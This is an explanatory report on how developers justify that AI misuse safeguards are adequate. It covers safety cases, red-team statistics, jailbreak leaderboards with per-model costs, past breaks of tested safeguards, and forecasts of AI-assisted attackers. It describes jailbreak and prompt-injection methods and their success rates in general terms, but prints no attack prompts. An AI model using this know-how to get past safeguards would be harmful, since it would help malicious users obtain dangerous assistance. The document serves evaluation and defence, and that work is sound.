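# AI safety claims and future attackers: margins, replacement and deadlines for safeguards

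## What does a claim that an AI model is safe to release promise?

Developers of large AI models test each new model before release and sometimes discover abilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as finding exploitable flaws in other people's software. A developer can then keep the model to itself or release it behind safeguards, which are measures meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. The AI company Anthropic combined these approaches in June 2026. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 has safeguards and is for the general public, while Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted and is for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The successors released in November follow the same pattern, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)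 credits the safeguards with making it possible to offer Fable to everyone. The public version still has the dangerous ability, so whether the release is safe depends on how well the safeguards hold, and against whom.

Safeguards usually come in layers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set for an imaginary developer. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check each request and answer and block the harmful ones. Users who keep making suspicious requests lose their accounts, and identity checks make it hard for them to open new ones. The developer also pays people to report weaknesses, and every 24 hours it retrains the model and the classifiers on the new reports.

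A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks are far more useful to an attacker than others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which unblock requests that were probably harmless; narrow jailbreaks, which unblock a specific harmful behaviour; and universal jailbreaks, each of which works across a wide range of harmful requests. Developers tend to report on the universal kind. Clymer and colleagues call a jailbreak universal only if it is trivial to apply and yields answers as good as the unprotected model would give. A stricter definition makes it easier for a developer to report that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

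Anthropic also concedes in the same post that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and it expects people to find some. So a claim that a model is safe has to mean something weaker than that nobody will ever jailbreak it, and most of the difficulty is in stating what that weaker claim is.

### From a test result to a release

Developers test their safeguards by having red teams attack them. A red team is a group of people, or increasingly of AI systems, that tries to find a safeguard's weaknesses before real attackers do. Its members may be employees, contractors or strangers taking part in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that a public bug bounty for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort. Participants found no universal jailbreak,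 but they did find two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced no jailbreaks.

Before those good results can justify a release, someone has to argue from "these people failed" to "the risk is acceptable". Such an argument, written out in full, is usually called a safety case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, borrows its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. Its *Safety cases at AISI* defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For misuse, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) allows for two kinds. The developer can show that the model is too weak to do the harm. If the model is strong enough, the argument has to rely on the red team's results.

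According to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the developer needs a measure of how well the safeguards performed, and a threshold on that measure, to turn the red team's result into a decision. One candidate is evasion cost, the time or money an attacker must spend to get a given number of harmful requests answered. The developer compares this with what real attackers would be willing to spend, converts the comparison into an estimate of harm, and releases the model if the estimate falls below a limit. Clymer and colleagues work through such a case in detail. The conversion into harm is the least reliable step. Google DeepMind's researchers write that red teaming can already measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The practice is also new, and the Frontier Model Forum,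 an industry body, reports only that some developers have begun exploring documents modelled on the safety cases of other industries.

### AISI's five steps

AISI set out a procedure for the whole process in February 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* came with a template of questions for developers to fill in, and a shorter post, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, summarises the steps:

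1. State the requirement. The developer writes down what the safeguards must achieve, preferably with the attackers it has in mind and the assumptions it is making.
2. Describe the safeguards. Some stop a person who has access to the system from getting harmful help, some keep that person out altogether, and some keep the other two kinds effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they suffice. This may come from red teams, from fixed sets of test requests or from automated attacks. Third parties should either collect the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
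4. Plan to repeat the assessment, because safeguards that were robust on the day of release may not stay so as new jailbreaks appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, both now and over time, and ideally show the reasoning to outsiders and publish a redacted version.

The fourth step is an open admission that the evidence goes out of date. For the first step, AISI's sample requirement is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyber attacks with the model. A requirement of this sort needs to name the attackers and the assumptions, which AISI presents only as a valuable addition. Otherwise it covers both a bored teenager and a foreign intelligence service, this year and in ten years, and no developer could meet it.

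### The terms a claim leaves out

Every claim that safeguards are good enough applies only to certain attackers, with limited skill, money, tools and information, and only for a certain period. Developers seldom state these limits alongside the claim, though research papers do so more often. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the attacker is a "novice" who has little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 available, and who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The argument doesn't cover a criminal group with paid staff, so the developer has to address that threat separately.

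Money is the easiest term to state. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. This is much more useful than saying "the safeguards held", because a reader can dispute whether $14,000 is high enough. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' example may have up to twice that sum to spend, so a test that stops at $14,000 does not cover even their weakest attacker.

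The kind of harm matters just as much. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, an AISI researcher said that jailbreaking a single model took something like five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Anyone who heard only the first figure would greatly overestimate how hard the model is to jailbreak for those other harms.

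Tools and information are harder to specify, because testers cannot use what does not exist yet. Google DeepMind gives its red team extra advantages because a real attacker might put in much more effort. That is sensible, but the sizes of both the advantage and the gap it is meant to close are unknown, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is enough.

The date is the term most often left out of safety claims. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an argument that the probability of catastrophe stays below some threshold, such as 0.1%, during a stated "deployment window". To extend the window, the developer must undergo a reassessment, much as operators in other industries must renew their certificates. A complete claim might be that, until 1 March, nobody who has under $30,000, no specialist training and only the AI tools now on sale will get the model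 to answer more than a few of 200 specified harmful requests. This sounds much less reassuring than "safe", but evidence could support it.

### When a failed search counts

Red-team evidence consists mostly of failed attempts to find a weakness. AISI argues in its post on safety cases that trusting this evidence requires a separate, positive argument that the search was reliable, for example that the red team had good incentives and enough ability.

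A red team's failure to find a serious flaw is stronger evidence of safety when the team was likely to find one. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has such a flaw. If the red team would find it nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9%. If the team would find it only one time in ten, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 47%. The red team's report could list the same hours of testing and the same result in both cases.

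In their example, Clymer and colleagues make the quality of the red team an explicit claim that the developer has to defend. Its members must be more competent on average than individual attackers, competitively resourced and well incentivised. This standard still compares individuals. The 2024 paper on safety cases raises a different worry, that evaluators may spend less effort looking for jailbreaks than users collectively spend after release. Users could then find jailbreaks that the red team missed, even if the team is better than any single attacker.

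### What 1,000 clean hours are worth

Suppose a red team attacks a safeguard for 1,000 hours without breaking it, and each hour carries the same independent chance *p* of a break. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − *p*)^1000, which is about 5% if *p* is 0.003 and smaller if *p* is larger. Because a clean record would be so unlikely at a rate above three breaks per 1,000 hours, statisticians take 0.003 per hour as the upper limit at 95% confidence.

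As a general rule, if an event does not occur in *n* trials, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients, because surgeons might otherwise read a complication rate of zero as proof that an operation is harmless.

For the safeguard, the limit allows up to about three breaks in the next 1,000 hours of attack, though the true rate may be far lower. An evaluator who began by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely would still put the chance of at least one break in those hours at about a half.

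If 10,000 people each spend ten hours trying to break the model after release, that adds up to 100,000 hours, and the ceiling rises to 300 breaks. To lower it to one break over those 100,000 hours, the developer would have needed 300,000 clean hours of testing, roughly 150 people working full time for a year. Jailbreaks can also spread, unlike surgical complications. In an assessment of its own safeguards, Anthropic says its most important threat model is a highly effective universal jailbreak that becomes publicly available and gives malicious users lasting access to help. One break may be enough for that to happen, unless the developer notices and repairs it in time.

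The assumption that hours are independent is also generous. Suppose that 50 testers each supplied 20 of the 1,000 hours, and that success depends on whether a person has a knack for this work. Then the sample is 50 people and the ceiling is 3/50, so up to 6% of people like these testers might succeed within 20 hours. Among 10,000 such people, that would be up to 600. The published total of hours isn't enough to determine whether to count hours or people.

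The words "people like these testers" matter most, because the rate *p* depends on the attacker as well as the safeguard. The launch tests of Fable 5 show how much results can vary. In tests where nobody tried to evade the safeguards, SC Media reports, the safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task. Anthropic's automated red team, with 400 turns to work in, succeeded in 5.4% of attempts, though mostly on simple tasks. The bug-bounty participants found two narrow jailbreaks in some 1,000 hours. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days they had extended it to some multi-step work, though not to completing long tasks. AISI cautioned that its results were interim and that the time taken did not measure how robust the safeguards were compared with other models'. The tests also defined success differently,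 so their results can't be used to rank the attackers. Still, the bug-bounty results alone would have given a reader little reason to expect AISI's team to find its jailbreak so quickly.

If a new AI tool makes attackers ten times faster, they can do in one hour what would take the testers ten, and the ceiling rises from three breaks per 1,000 hours to thirty. If the tool lets them find weaknesses that the testers could not have found in any amount of time, the 1,000 hours of testing set no ceiling, and another 1,000 hours with the same testers would not help. Attackers have strong motives to look for such tools. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic as expecting adversaries to try to get around Fable 5's protections, because what they protect is valuable to anyone who could make money from cyberattacks.

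Cryptographers have faced this problem for decades. They approve an encryption method because skilled people have tried and failed to break it, but the method must also withstand future attackers with better computers and better mathematics. Quantum computers are the most extreme example. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough one could efficiently solve the problems on which most public-key encryption relies, and an eavesdropper can record messages today and decrypt them once such a computer exists. Cryptographers could not test their methods against a computer that nobody had built, so they developed other precautions. They leave a security margin, which is the distance between the best known attack and the point at which protection fails. They try to build systems in which an algorithm can be replaced without stopping everything that uses it, a property known as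 crypto-agility. They also set deadlines for users to move off old methods before anyone has broken them. Cryptographers can often count the steps that the best known attack would take, which gives them an advantage over AI developers, who get no such number when a red team fails to break a model's safeguards.

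## Have safeguards that passed their tests later been broken?

Yes, this has happened several times. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere broke 12 published defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%. The defences' designers had mostly reported rates near zero. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that an automated attack had got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Human red-teamers had previously spent over 3,700 hours attacking that system, with only one full success.

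The classifiers' failure is more troubling because Anthropic had tested them hard. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early bug bounty in which the company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to draw detailed answers to all ten of a set of forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months.

Anthropic's researchers have since built a successor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports over 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counts 198,000 attempts and adds that testers still found non-universal jailbreaks. The successor's results came out a month before the institute announced its attack. Much of the evidence for both systems was hours of human effort, which are a poor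 guide to how an automated attack will fare.

### Safeguards have become harder to break

Even so, the best safeguards now take experts much longer to break than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) drew on two years of testing for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025. Its testers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they attacked. But for biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one model and over 7 hours to break another released six months later, a roughly 40-fold increase. The expert could use a publicly known weakness to break the older model but had to develop a new universal jailbreak for the newer one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop one.

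This is real progress, but the figure of 40 comes from comparing two unnamed models in one of the most heavily defended domains. If the models came from different companies, part of the increase may reflect differences between developers. AISI's Xander Davies presented the same comparison in *State of Jailbreaks*, where he called attack time a "pretty rough metric". He also said that some providers' latest models took his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Given that tenfold gap between models on sale at the same time, the figure depends heavily on which two are compared.

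AISI attributes the improvement to the money and work that some companies have put into extra layers of protection. General capability seems to contribute little. Using data from a public competition, AISI compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with their resistance to attack, and differences in the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A developer therefore can't assume that its next model will be harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

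AISI's later results mostly concern cyber misuse and show no second jump of this size. In spring 2026 its testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

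AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. Six hours for a cyber jailbreak may still be an improvement, since one of the models in Davies' talk took only about ten minutes to jailbreak outside the biological domain, but nobody has published a matched pair of cyber tests that would settle this.

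Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, worked on attacks of this kind for a decade and spent most of it convinced that defenders could not win. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he now thinks defenders have the advantage, at least in stopping models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over a long exchange. To get such help, an attacker has to make the model understand a harmful aim and keep cooperating through thousands of words without any monitor noticing. Gleave is more pessimistic about requests that also have legitimate uses. For example, he said that writing a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence on a computer, is not that different from writing an ordinary operating system driver.

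### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Gleave's organisation produced the most systematic comparison of rival models' safeguards. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,500 attacks against four leading models. They drew 1,000 of the attacks at random from a large pool, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The attacks were meant to get the models' help with 360 harmful goals, divided evenly among chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half of the goals called for specialist technical information, and the other half made the harmful intent plain.

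Running every attack on every goal would have taken too many resources, so the testers screened the attacks in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight goals per domain. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on a set of 24, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72 of the domain's goals. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

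| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

For cyber misuse alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $24. The figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. Unlike the $58, the $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. Nobody found a jailbreak at that price. The bound uses the run of failures to estimate the least an attacker would have to spend on the same kind of search to find a jailbreak, if one exists.

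Expertise helped a great deal against the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-chosen attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The expert's choices succeeded most where random search had already done well, which Timm and colleagues take as a sign that expertise improved attacks on known weaknesses but didn't uncover new kinds. Against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the expert found no more than random search did.

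Newer versions of a model did not always have better safeguards either. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains the expert found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

The testers fixed all 1,500 attacks in advance. They left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because running them across so many goals would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress, so the omission matters most for the two models with clean results. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The test identifies models that are easy to break with widely accessible techniques, but an attacker who adapts to a model's responses may still break one that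 passes.

FAR.AI also ran its attacks on GPT-5.5, in the week of 29 June, and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. A few months earlier, AISI's testers had developed one in six hours. OpenAI's updates in between may explain some of the discrepancy, and the two groups defined success differently. But anyone who had seen only FAR.AI's result could easily have overestimated the model's safeguards. Gleave doesn't regard a clean result as proof of safety, and he thinks a determined expert could break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

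The grading may also have missed some successes. FAR.AI used AI graders, which it checked against human judgements of 600 responses. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of successful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every goal would score about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. They probably aren't spread evenly, since the graders still found universal jailbreaks in biology, where they missed about a third of successes. Timm and colleagues accept that the true counts may be higher, but argue that the ranking of the models would stay the same.

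The testers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Jailbreaks can make a model less competent, and on the podcast Gleave mentioned a study in which accuracy fell by up to 92%. He also pointed to newer work at Anthropic, which found that this loss of accuracy almost disappears in recent models. AISI reports that the information its universal jailbreaks extract is nearly as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards. Developers therefore can't count on jailbreaks making a model's answers too inaccurate to be useful.

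FAR.AI has promised to add new models as they come out, but in November its announcement still listed the same four models as in July. Other organisations have tested newer ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, it gives 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November. These breaks need not be universal. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 44% chance of at least one break against Neon and a 13% chance against Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index on 1 December. It tests whether models keep refusing under common attacks, so a good score would also not show that a model resists uncommon ones.

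### Why tested claims fail

A safeguard can pass its tests and later fail because the tests were weak, because many more people search for a jailbreak after release, or because later attackers are better than the testers were. The public record has good evidence of weak tests and at least one clear case of better attackers, but surprisingly little evidence that isolates the effect of more people searching.

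The claims for the 12 published defences failed mainly because the testing was weak. The designers could have tested against attackers who adapted to the defence, but typically had not. The near-zero attack success rates were therefore misleading from the start, and attackers did not have to improve for the claims to fail. Even a small restriction on testers can greatly reduce the measured success rate. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, attacks limited to a single message succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% of the time against GPT-5.4. When attackers could continue the conversation, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. A developer that published only the single-message figures would understate the success of these more persistent attackers by a factor of about five for Claude Opus 4.5 and nine for GPT-5.4.

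More searching should uncover more jailbreaks, as the arithmetic of red-team hours implies, but it's hard to find a case where only the amount of searching changed. Davies describes launches where a model looks robust in the developer's own report, but people quickly post harmful outputs online. Davies' explanation is that the developer had strengthened the safeguards for only some kinds of request, and people were posting outputs from other kinds, so these launches don't clearly show the effect of more people searching. The repeated tests of GPT-5.6 are better evidence, because the same institute kept finding universal jailbreaks as it ran more rounds, and expected still more.

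The public record probably misses some of these failures. In Gleave's podcast conversation, jailbreaks of the best-defended models were likened to zero-days, software flaws the maker does not yet know about. Attackers can profit from keeping such flaws secret, and someone who spends weeks finding a jailbreak has the same incentive. A lack of published breaks after release is therefore weaker evidence that safeguards have held than it may appear, especially for models with valuable capabilities.

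Anthropic's original classifiers are the clearest case of a safeguard that failed because attackers improved. Human testers had spent thousands of hours on them, so a lack of effort is not a good explanation for the failure. AISI believes its automated attack was the first to succeed against the system, so the earlier testers probably had nothing like it. Davies expects more failures of this kind. He said that over two years his team had responded to each advance by defenders with more sophisticated attacks.

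Whether a later break reflects a weak test or better attackers depends on what methods the testers could have used at the time. A developer can correct a weak test by giving its red team more freedom and more skilled members, and it can allow for a larger number of attackers by paying for more hours of testing. To allow for better attackers, it must estimate how much they will improve while the model is on sale.

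## Can the strength of future attackers be forecast?

Researchers can partly forecast the strength of future attackers. They track how quickly AI models improve and get cheaper, and one large study has related a model's general capability to its success at jailbreaking other models. But there is no comparable count of the people who attempt jailbreaks. An attacker's strength depends on the capability of the AI models it can use, its compute and budget, the number of people or agents working on the attack, the time they have, and what they know about the defence. These grow at very different rates, so a single figure for how much stronger attackers get each year would be misleading. Budget, time and the number of people or agents mostly determine how many attempts attackers can make, while capability and knowledge mostly change the chance that an attempt works.

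### How fast each part grows

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one index of model capability. It found that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

Attackers can't use the best closed models freely, because the developers run safeguards and can ban accounts. But they can download an open-weight model, strip out its safety training and use it with nobody watching. The lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones is therefore a useful guide to when attackers will get a given capability. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag in cyber capabilities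 is six to seven months, according to an October entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

The choice of benchmark affects these estimates. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. Public scores may therefore overstate the abilities of open models. Still, the best open models are already useful for attacking software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each.

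Compute is growing quickly too. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. These figures cover all users, and the share used by attackers is unknown. If that share stayed constant and every attempt took the same amount of compute, attackers could make 4.6 times as many attempts as a year earlier. For a safeguard that no one broke in 1,000 hours of testing, the upper limit on breaks after release would rise from 300 to almost 1,400.

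Estimates of how fast attackers' AI costs are falling differ widely. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The annual fall slows from 75-fold just after a model first reaches that score to about 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that quality-adjusted prices fall only about twofold a year, and that the price per completed task has stopped falling because newer models generate much more text per task.

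FAR.AI's estimate of more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose an attacker spent $14,000 entirely on its own AI tools. A year later, the same work would cost about $1,100 at Roodman and Bye's rate, $6,700 at Zhu's quality-adjusted rate, and still $14,000 if the price per completed task stayed flat. If the attacker instead spent the money querying the target model, it couldn't switch to a cheaper one. Zhu found that the price of an unchanged model falls only about 10% a year, so the work would still cost $12,700. An evasion cost is therefore hard to project unless the developer also says what the attacker would be paying for.

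The number of attackers is the hardest part to measure. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that chips made in the next two years could power at least tens of millions of agents, and perhaps hundreds of millions, running today's best models. An attacker with a thousand agents could put in 100,000 hours of work in just over four days, though an agent's hour may be worth more or less than a human tester's. Multiplying this growth in agents by the growth in compute would count the same chips twice. The capacity to run more agents also doesn't show that anyone intends to use them for attacks. Epoch AI polled US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share experiencing cyber incidents.

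The time attackers will have is easier to forecast, because the developer largely controls it. If a model stays on sale for a year, attackers have a year to work on it, whereas testers may have had only days or weeks.

Testers often know more about the defence at first than outside attackers do. OpenAI gave AISI custom configurations of its systems to test, and AISI's testers used manual and automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring. Outsiders can learn by probing the released product and sharing what they find, but there is no standard measure of how quickly they catch up.

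### The capability gap

Researchers have studied how model capability affects jailbreaking more systematically than they have studied the other parts of an attacker's strength. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models so that they would not refuse to act as attackers, then tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which served only as targets.

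Each attacker tried to get the target to comply with 50 harmful requests, with up to about 25 attempts at each. The researchers counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. They repeated this with up to four published attack methods per attacker-target pair and kept the best result. To measure general capability, they used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from mathematics to law. The strongest attacker answered 62% of the questions correctly, a score of 0.62.

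More capable models were better attackers. Averaged over all targets, an attacker's success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. More capable targets were also harder to break. As a target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, success declined gradually, and once the target was ahead, it fell rapidly. Panfilov and colleagues concluded that success depends on how the attacker compares with the target, and they expressed the comparison as a capability gap:

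capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

The gap is zero when the two models have the same score, and positive when the attacker's is higher. The logit gives more weight to differences near the top and bottom of the scale. A rise from 0.20 to 0.30 adds 0.54 to a model's logit, but a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.50. The researchers chose the logit partly because the second rise may represent a bigger improvement in capability.

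For each target, they then fitted a straight line:

logit(success rate) = *k* × capability gap + *b*

Here *k* determines how strongly success responds to the gap, and *b* determines how vulnerable the target is to an attacker with the same score. Converting the line back into a success rate gives an S-shaped curve. Success is close to zero when the attacker is far behind, rises steeply when the two are close, and levels off near 100% when the attacker is far ahead.

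Panfilov and colleagues based their forecasts on the median line, with *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. On this line, an attacker that matches its target succeeds on 31% of requests. An attacker needs a gap of about +0.46 to succeed on half.

Suppose a developer releases a model that scores 0.80 and leaves it unchanged. An attacker that scores 0.62 has a gap of 0.49 − 1.39 = −0.90, and the median line predicts success on about 9% of requests. Later, an attacker that scores 0.85 becomes available. Its gap is 1.73 − 1.39, or about +0.35, and its predicted success rate is 45%. The best available attacker is now predicted to succeed five times as often against the same safeguards.

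The median line gives these predictions for other pairs:

| Attacker's score | Target at 0.80 | Target at 0.90 | Target at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 9% | 2% | under 1% |
| 0.85 | 45% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.898 (assumed for a human) | 64% | 30% | 11% |

Each column shows an unchanged model becoming more vulnerable as attackers improve, while each row shows the same attacker becoming less effective against newer models. If open-weight models keep trailing frontier models by four to ten months, an open-weight model will match an unchanged frontier model within a year of the latter's release, and the gap will then turn positive. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open model.

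### What happens to human red teams

The bottom row of the table is a forecast about human attackers, although none took part in the study. Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human red-teamer has a fixed exam score of 0.898. They predict that human red-teaming will become less effective once models surpass human-level general capability.

This would make it harder to interpret a red team's failure to find jailbreaks. If people find fewer jailbreaks in each new model, the safeguards may have improved, or the model may have become more capable than its testers. In the second case, a more capable AI attacker might still break it. A developer that relied on human testers alone could then report steadily better results while its protection against AI-assisted attackers stayed the same or got worse.

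AI attackers have already overtaken people in at least one setting. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In a replica of an earlier public competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Even without special training, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when limited to a single attack.

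These results show that AI attackers have improved relative to people, but not that people have become less effective against newer targets. To find that out, someone would have to test similar human teams on several generations of models. Prompt injection also differs from the misuse that most safety claims address, because the user is usually the victim.

The forecast also assumes that human attackers' capability stays fixed, which is questionable. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people keep learning and can transfer a discovery from one kind of request to another. Human testers can use AI tools too, so their effective capability may rise along with the models'. The forecast is more plausible for people working without AI than for red teams in general.

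### How far to trust the forecast

The study's general pattern is more reliable than its exact percentages. The pattern held on a second set of 50 requests, all unambiguously harmful and related to catastrophic risks. Every attacker did better on this set than on the original, which is worrying because these requests are closer to the harms that safety claims are meant to rule out.

The numerical forecasts are weaker, especially for today's models. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and every closed reasoning model scored higher than every attacker. The study therefore has no data on attackers that overtake such a target, as in the example with scores of 0.85 and 0.80. The curve also fitted some of the most capable targets badly, explaining only about 30% of the variation in success rates against OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about 60% for the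 average target.

The predicted decline of human red-teaming depends heavily on using the logit. Panfilov and colleagues also tried defining the gap as the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores, which fitted their data marginally better. They preferred the logit because they expected it to work better for future models near the top of the scale. Under the alternative definition, a human at 0.898 facing a target with a perfect score has a gap of only −0.11, so the fitted model would predict little further loss of effectiveness. The data contain too few models near the top of the scale to show which definition is right.

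The logit also makes the forecast very sensitive to small differences between high scores. Going from 0.97 to 0.99 widens the gap as much as going from 0.62 to 0.83. If two models' scores near the top of the scale differ by two points because of flawed exam questions or chance, the formula will produce a large difference in capability.

A general exam is an imperfect measure of attacking skill. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social-science subjects, such as psychology, than with their scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion. They also warn that special training could turn a weak model into a much stronger attacker without changing its exam score much. This seemed a limited problem at the time, because models trained to attack one target often did poorly against newer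 ones. GPT-Red also worked on targets and scenarios outside its training, which is evidence that the problem is no longer so limited. OpenAI used as much compute to train GPT-Red as for some of its largest post-training runs, so training a similar model would be beyond most attackers' budgets for now.

Special training can help the defender just as much. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and it then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. A developer can therefore make a model much more robust in ways that a general capability score would not predict, although GPT-5.6 may not resist a different attacker equally well.

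Four early Llama models from Meta, three from the Llama 2 series and one from Llama 3, were much harder to break than their exam scores implied. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that unusually intensive safety training was responsible. The fitted line for the smallest has a *b* of −4.15. On that line, moving from a gap of −0.90 to +0.35 raises the predicted success rate from about 0.5% to 2%. On o3's line, the same change raises it from 46% to 75%. A developer therefore can't tell from the capability gap alone whether its model is in serious danger.

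Strong safety training may make models more likely to refuse harmless requests, as the Llama 2 models were known to do sometimes. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. AISI's competition data showed only a weak link between capability and robustness, whereas Panfilov and colleagues found a close one once they left out the four early Llama models. Their targets ranged from tiny models to some of the best of early 2025, which may have made the effect of capability easier to see.

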